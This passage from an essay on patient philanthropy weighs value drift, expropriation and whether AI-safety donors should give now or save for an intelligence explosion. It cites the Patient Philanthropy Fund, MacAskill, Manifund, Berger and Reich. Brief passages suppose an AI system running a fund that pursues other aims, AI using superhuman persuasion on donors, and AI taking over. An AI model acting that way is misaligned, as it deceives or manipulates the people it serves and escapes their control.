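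Outside enforcement seems to affect how managers behave. In *Valuing the Right to Sue*, Galle (2017) found that when US states let donors sue the foundations they had given to, donations rose and foundations spent a smaller share on administration. He later put the fall in overhead and executive pay at 5 to 10%, and conceded that other parts of the same laws might explain it. But donors can't sue after they die, so a long-lived fund has to give that right to someone else, whose values may also change.

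Having several trustees helps if those who drift are replaced before they form a majority. Suppose a fund has five trustees, each with an independent 10% chance of drifting in a year. If the others notice and replace any drifted trustees at the end of each year, the chance that a majority drifts in any given year is less than 1%. If nobody is replaced for five years, the chance that a majority has drifted rises to one in three. Trustees with the same friends and employers won't drift independently, so the real protection is weaker. Trammell passed on a suggestion from the philosopher William MacAskill that a committee could replace one member every few years, so that no single successor inherits the whole fund.

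Donors can also give up control before their own values change. Hoeijmakers (2020), in *The case for investing to give later*, guessed that a committed donor could cut the short-term risk of drift from about 10% a year to 2% with a well-designed legal vehicle, such as a donor-advised fund or a committee of trustees, but stressed that the 2% was very uncertain. That cut would raise the chance that the money still serves its purpose after ten years from 35% to 82%. Putting money in a donor-advised fund ensures that it goes to charity, but the donor can still change their mind about which one. People also can't easily transfer money they haven't earned yet, so a pledge of future income, or of shares that an AI company's employee can't yet sell, remains exposed to personal drift.

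A time limit avoids most of the problem, but it also means the fund can't wait very long. John Olin, who funded conservative causes, decided that his foundation should not last forever, in case liberals took it over as they had the Ford Foundation. A hazard rate understates his worry, because it counts drifted money as worthless to the donor, and Olin feared the money would work against him. It's hard to know what charitable aims the Ford Foundation drifted from, because Henry Ford's family made the gift largely to avoid a tax bill that would have forced them to give up control of the company. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Should Foundations Exist in Perpetuity?* raises the objection that any limit is arbitrary, since the strictest way to follow donors' wishes would be to make them give everything away while they're alive.

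### The Patient Philanthropy Fund

Founders Pledge tried to combine some of these safeguards in a 2020 proposal. It suggested a legally fixed objective of providing "maximum benefit to all sentient beings, regardless of where or when they exist," and deliberately left investing out of that objective so that trustees could change strategy. Preventing drift would depend mostly on choosing the first trustees well and having a solid process for replacing them.

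The Patient Philanthropy Fund launched in 2021 as a special trust inside Founders Pledge's UK entity. Founders Pledge plans to make it independent when it reaches $100 million, or after ten years if it has at least $10 million by then. Until then, the fund is also exposed to any drift at Founders Pledge. Founders Pledge's *What the Patient Philanthropy Fund has achieved in its first three years* (2024) reports that £1.52 million of donations had grown to £1.99 million in a global index fund. The charity hoped to reach $10 million within a couple of years.

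The Patient Philanthropy Fund is still well short of $10 million. Founders Pledge's *Patient Philanthropy Fund* page lists a balance of $3,249,320, which would take about 23 years to reach that amount at 5% a year without new donations. The fund makes one small grant a year to keep in practice. In September 2025 it gave $5,393, less than 0.2% of its current balance, to METR, an organisation that measures how fast AI capabilities are advancing.

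Five years is too short to test whether the fund will resist drift, but its design has visible weak points. All five committee members, including Trammell and Hoeijmakers, have worked for or advised organisations in or close to effective altruism, so whatever changes one member's mind may well change the others'. A court would also struggle to find that any grant clearly broke the objective proposed in 2020. The fund's website now describes its objective as safeguarding the future of humanity. The earlier wording was only a starting idea, so nobody has broken a promise, but the change would matter to a donor who cares mainly about animals.

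Founders Pledge's 2020 list of risks included both control ending up in the wrong hands and trustees failing to take up new moral insights. Wiblin suggested letting trustees choose their successors from an intellectual community whose views would change through argument and research. That works for donors who trust the community more than their own present opinions. Other donors will want tighter rules, which will sometimes stop trustees who are right. For example, a charter that required the fund to keep investing for a century would restrain trustees who had merely become impatient, but also those who had good evidence that it was time to spend.

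## Giving now or later for AI safety

Donors who fund AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI from causing catastrophic harm, mostly argue about delays of a few years. Trammell guessed that drift and expropriation together pose a risk of 0.5% a year. At that rate, a fund has a 97.5% chance of lasting five years, so the risk would hardly matter. But his guess comes from centuries in which nothing like very capable AI arrived. If AI changes who holds power and what money can buy, most of the danger to a fund will fall around the time of that change, and a yearly average from the past won't capture it.

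Donors deciding whether to fund AI safety now or later need to estimate the probability that money held through the arrival of very capable AI will be seized, diverted to other aims or made useless. A 20% chance of loss over five years equals about 4.4% a year, but the yearly figure is misleading if nearly all the risk comes from one event. If that event comes after ten years instead of five, the chance of loss is still about 20%, whereas a steady 4.4% a year would bring it to 36%.

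The same is true if nobody knows the date. Suppose very capable AI has a 20% chance of arriving each year, and its arrival destroys one fund in five. Until it arrives, a fund faces a hazard of 4% a year. If that hazard were permanent, the fund would have only a 13% chance of lasting fifty years. But its chance is at least 80%, because it has to survive the arrival only once.

### Ways to lose the money

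Besides p, the donor needs to know m, the number of times over the money grows, and v, the value of a dollar spent later compared with a dollar spent now, provided it survives and can still buy something useful. The possible mishaps affect different parts of the sum:

| What happens | Kind of risk | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| A state nationalises AI companies without compensation | Expropriation | Raises p for a fund that holds only their shares; lowers m for a diversified fund |
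| A state puts a special tax on AI companies | Partial loss | Lowers m |
| Governments and courts stop protecting property | Expropriation | Raises p |
| A newly rich donor adopts other aims | Value drift | Raises p |
| An AI system running the fund pursues other aims | Value drift | Raises p |
| AI shares crash, or rivals overtake the companies | Investment risk | Lowers m |
| Abundance or catastrophe leaves money without a use | Neither expropriation nor drift | Raises p |

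A charity's tax exemption doesn't protect it from a tax on AI companies, because the companies pay before their shareholders get anything. If such taxes take half the gain on shares that would otherwise have grown tenfold, the charity's holding still grows 5.5-fold. The donor's expected loss is the same as from a 45% chance of losing everything.

AI could also take the money by force, which would be expropriation, though the donor would probably face greater harms by then. A subtler danger is that AI changes what donors want. Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?*, a rough research note, lists superhuman persuasion tailored to individuals among the challenges of an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems speed up AI research so much that capabilities rise very fast. Donors who still had billions to give away would be obvious targets for this kind of persuasion.

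According to the same note, shares in today's leading AI companies are a better investment if AI research becomes fully automated soon. The longer full automation takes, the more likely it is that a slump in the field will crash their valuations or that other companies will overtake them. A donor who holds AI shares while waiting to give is therefore also betting that automation will come soon.

A donor has no historical record from which to calculate p. Past asset seizures and foundations that drifted from their founders' values suggest what can go wrong, but the donor has to guess how likely it is this time.

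### MacAskill's case for waiting

The philosopher William MacAskill thinks large donors should save most of their money and spend it during the intelligence explosion. He made the argument in a 2026 Forethought podcast with his colleague Tom Davidson, *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, which presents it as early research.

MacAskill thinks a donor who takes very capable AI seriously should expect to make plausibly 10 to 100 times the original investment, because the market doesn't seem to have priced it in. Over five years, that would mean growth of 58% to 151% a year. Most of this gain depends on other investors being wrong about AI. Trammell's patient donor earns a much smaller premium, which comes from other investors' impatience.

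His case also rests on what the money could buy. At present, an AI safety organisation that receives a large grant has to find, hire and train people, which limits how fast it can grow. AI that can fully replace human workers would remove this limit. As Forethought explains in the timelines note, once an AI system can do a job, an employer can run as many equally skilled copies as it can pay for, without searching for candidates. Donors could fund copies to work on defences against biological weapons, on information security, or on understanding how AI systems work internally. They could also fund neglected subjects such as population ethics, where research needs little besides thinking.

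MacAskill and Davidson also expect what they call "crazy philanthropic bargains." When intellectual work becomes abundant, some things will become much cheaper relative to others, and donors who adapt faster than large institutions could take advantage of the lower prices for a while.

All this depends on the explosion lasting long enough for donors to act. The timelines note examines what happens if AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. In the 2027 case, there is little time to use AI workers that people can still control before far more capable systems arrive. The note considers a slower explosion more likely if automation comes later, and that would give donors more time to hire these workers. It concludes that money meant to prevent an AI takeover probably achieves the most if automation is closer to ten years away than two.

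MacAskill himself worries that giving well may depend on learning from real projects one after another, which no amount of AI labour can speed up. He also thinks the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors, presumably because a small grant rarely runs into hiring limits.

In its summary of the episode, Forethought highlights value drift, not seizure, as the risk to money saved over a long period. It suggests that donors bind their future selves, for instance by irrevocably giving the money to independent foundations whose constitutions fix their purpose.

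A binding constitution helps guard against the donor's changes of mind. Hoeijmakers's rough guesses are that drift has a 10% chance each year for an unprotected donor and 2% for one with a good legal vehicle, so binding would cut the chance of drift over five years from 41% to about 10%. But those figures describe ordinary times, and somebody whose wealth has just grown a hundredfold may change faster. A constitution also wouldn't stop a government from taking the shares, and it might force trustees to follow instructions written before anyone knew what the explosion would look like.

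### Manifund's reply

On 7 August 2026, Manifund, a platform that funds AI safety and other projects, published *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, a reply to an argument it had seen in draft. According to the reply, MacAskill estimates that a large donor might want to give away 5% of their current philanthropic budget by the end of 2029. Manifund thinks the figure should be 30–50%. For a donor with $10 billion, that would mean giving $3–5 billion instead of $500 million.

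The 5% figure warrants some caution because Forethought doesn't seem to have published the draft. In late November, the newest article on William MacAskill's Forethought staff page was dated 23 June. Forethought released another podcast with him about philanthropy on 17 October, but its newsletter listed no written version of the argument in the following month.

Manifund's main objection is that other donors already own the same assets. Many people who expect to give to AI safety have their wealth in companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, so if those shares soar, they all get richer together. Manifund imagines a donor who could give $1 billion this year and supply half of all the funding. If the donor waits until the money has grown tenfold, the $100 billion a year that others are waiting to give will also have grown tenfold, to $1 trillion, and the donor's $10 billion will be about 1%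 of the total. If influence depends on the donor's share of the funding, waiting cuts it by a factor of fifty.

A reader of the post doubted the returns, arguing that if it were that easy to earn outsized profits while limiting risk, everyone able to follow MacAskill's advice should instead start a competitor to the trading firm Jane Street.

Manifund also argues that organisations, however much money they have, need time to work out what to do, build trust among their staff and earn legitimacy outside. Donors need practice too, and the more they give now, the more results they can learn from. MacAskill accepts much of this. He told Davidson that spending now in ways that let donors give more, and more effectively, at the crucial time will often look best. Manifund replies that this category overlaps heavily with ordinary donations, since a grant that pays for good work now also builds an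 organisation that can absorb more money later.

MacAskill and Manifund disagree mostly about how much is worth funding today. MacAskill sees good opportunities for perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Manifund thinks there are far more. It points to elections, and expects campaigns to spend $20 billion on American ones in 2026 alone. It also suggests giving $100 million to its own regranting programme, so it benefits when donors give sooner.

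Manifund's other objection is about control. MacAskill suggests that donors could eventually let an aligned AI, meaning one that reliably pursues the aims people intend, run a foundation. Manifund answers that donors who wait for better AI and then pay it a fortune to work on alignment are "just letting AI take over." This is a strong objection to letting AI choose the grants, because the donor would have to trust the system before funding the research that might justify that trust. It's a weaker objection to using AI systems as researchers while people still check their budget and results. Manifund itself wants to use more AI for good while people have some control over it.

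The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz went further, in a passage quoted by a commenter on the forum version of *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*. He thinks money spent later will be "vastly less impactful," because by then humanity will either have lost or be winning with plenty of funding. He leaves out the period MacAskill cares about most, when the intelligence explosion has begun but nobody yet knows how it will end. How much that omission weakens his argument depends heavily on whether the period lasts months or years.

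Another comment on the post traces the disagreement to different aims. MacAskill thinks that even if humanity survives, the future could range from mediocre to extremely good, and that steering it towards the best outcomes matters more than preventing extinction. This view gives donors more reason to wait, because the ways to influence that future may be clearer once the explosion has begun. Donors who mainly want to prevent an AI takeover have to spend before one happens.

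### How much other money is coming

The value of a later dollar depends heavily on how much other donors give. Alexander Berger, who runs the grantmaker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), estimated this future giving in a public discussion on 9 July 2026, published as Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*. He put the philanthropic assets of the OpenAI Foundation and of donors linked to Anthropic at perhaps $400 billion. If they spend 10% a year, which he thought was not a crazy assumption, that comes to $40 billion a year, or roughly five times the Gates Foundation's annual spending. He stressed that the figure depends on the valuations of two potentially volatile companies.

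The political theorist Rob Reich thought the estimate could be far too high. In earlier booms, he said, even wealthy people gave away only 1% or 1.5% of their wealth a year. At that rate, $400 billion would yield $4–6 billion a year. But he thought donors might spend much faster if they believe their own forecasts. If AI brings material abundance within 10 or 20 years, fewer causes may need their money by then.

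Berger concluded that donors who have cash now should probably spend faster. If a lot more money is coming, they can fill the most cost-effective gaps before others do, and build organisations that can use the money when it arrives. Reich's doubts weaken this reasoning somewhat. If the newly rich give little, the gaps will still be there in five years, and a donor who has saved will be one of the few able to fill them.

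### The break-even chance of loss

Waiting does more good than giving now if m(1 − p)v is above 1. The chance of loss at which the two are equally good is therefore 1 − 1/(mv):

| | v = 1 | v = 0.5 | v = 0.2 | v = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| m = 10 | 90% | 80% | 50% | 0% |
| m = 100 | 99% | 98% | 95% | 90% |

If the money grows tenfold and a later dollar does as much good as one today, giving now does more good only if the chance of losing the money to expropriation or value drift exceeds 90%. If other funding also grows tenfold and a later dollar does only a tenth as much good, giving now is better whenever there is any chance of loss.

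The bottom row may overstate the benefit of waiting, because a hundredfold return on AI shares would also make the other donors who hold them a hundred times richer. If v then falls to 0.01, waiting only breaks even, before counting any risk of loss. A donor gains from a high return only if it exceeds what the cause's other funders earn or if later dollars accomplish more.

Manifund assumes that a donor's influence depends on their share of total funding. This is the η = 1 case of the spending rule, in which doubling total funding halves the good done by the next dollar. In Manifund's example, total funding grows 500-fold, from $2 billion to about $1 trillion a year, while the donor's money grows only tenfold. Waiting would break even only if AI labour and bargains made each dollar about 50 times as productive.

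If we use Berger's figure of $40 billion a year instead of Manifund's $100 billion, and keep the tenfold growth, the necessary improvement is about 21-fold. With Reich's $4–6 billion, it is only three- or fourfold. All these figures assume that the new money goes to the donor's own cause, but much of it won't. Berger expects many donors to choose causes outside AI. So a donor could accept Manifund's account of who owns AI shares and still want to wait, if they expect those owners to give slowly or to other causes.

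A donor who is unsure about the future should average the product of m and v, not average each separately. Suppose AI is equally likely to boom, with m = 10 and v = 0.1, or to stall, with m = 1 and v = 1. The product is 1 in both cases, so waiting breaks even. But the separate averages are 5.5 and 0.55, and multiplying them gives about 3, which makes waiting look three times as good as it is.

It also matters whether the donor's losses coincide with everyone else's. If a crash or nationalisation destroys four-fifths of the cause's funding, a dollar held outside AI shares does five times as much good in the η = 1 case. This is a reason to keep some money in other assets, even at a lower expected return, although a crash would probably also slow AI progress and make the work less urgent.

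The break-even rule applies to each additional dollar, not the whole fortune. If giving now is better at first, a donor should give only until saving the next dollar would do as much good as giving it.

### Pledges, donor-advised funds and completed gifts

Donors who pledge to give later still hold the money, so it remains exposed to seizure, a fall in the value of their shares and their own change of heart. A public pledge is embarrassing to break, but it may leave the donor a lot of freedom. Reich pointed out that the OpenAI Foundation, which had pledged to give away $1 billion by the end of 2026, could legally meet the pledge by putting much of the money into a donor-advised fund. Berger suspected that the foundation would say it wasn't allowed to do this.

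A donor-advised fund commits the money to charity but not to a particular cause. If the account holds AI shares, it is as exposed to a crash or nationalisation as the donor was. Such funds also can't normally pay for election campaigns, even if the donor later decides that politics matters most.

Reich called donor-advised funds a scandal. Donors get their full tax benefit immediately but don't have to pay out a minimum each year, and the organisations that hold the accounts earn fees while the money stays invested. He said wealth advisers were already marketing them to newly rich Anthropic employees. Berger was less worried, because he understood that the accounts pay out about 20% a year on average, compared with about 5% for private foundations. Reich accepted an average of 15 to 20% but noted that the industry doesn't publish figures for each fund. An average of 20% could mean that half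 the money goes out at 40% a year and the other half never moves.

A donor who puts everything into an American private foundation can't follow MacAskill's plan of holding total giving to 5% until the end of 2029, because the foundation generally has to pay out about 5% of its assets every year. A donor-advised fund has no such requirement, but it doesn't bind the donor to a cause in the way MacAskill and Davidson suggest.

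After donors give money to a working charity, they can't take it back if their values change. Once the charity spends it on research or salaries, no government can seize it and a market crash can't undo the work. Any money the charity keeps in reserve can still be seized or lose value, and the charity's own values may drift before it spends the money.

Reich thinks Silicon Valley donors want to be effective, spend everything in their lifetimes and avoid hiring a large staff, and that they can usually manage only two of the three. He proposes giving through an organisation that pools donors' money, such as Coefficient Giving, which has about 180 staff. This lets donors give their money away quickly, but if many donors do this, a change of aims at one organisation could affect much of the field's funding. MacAskill proposes using AI to do the staff's work instead, which keeps the staff small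 but leaves the money exposed to expropriation and value drift until the AI is good enough.
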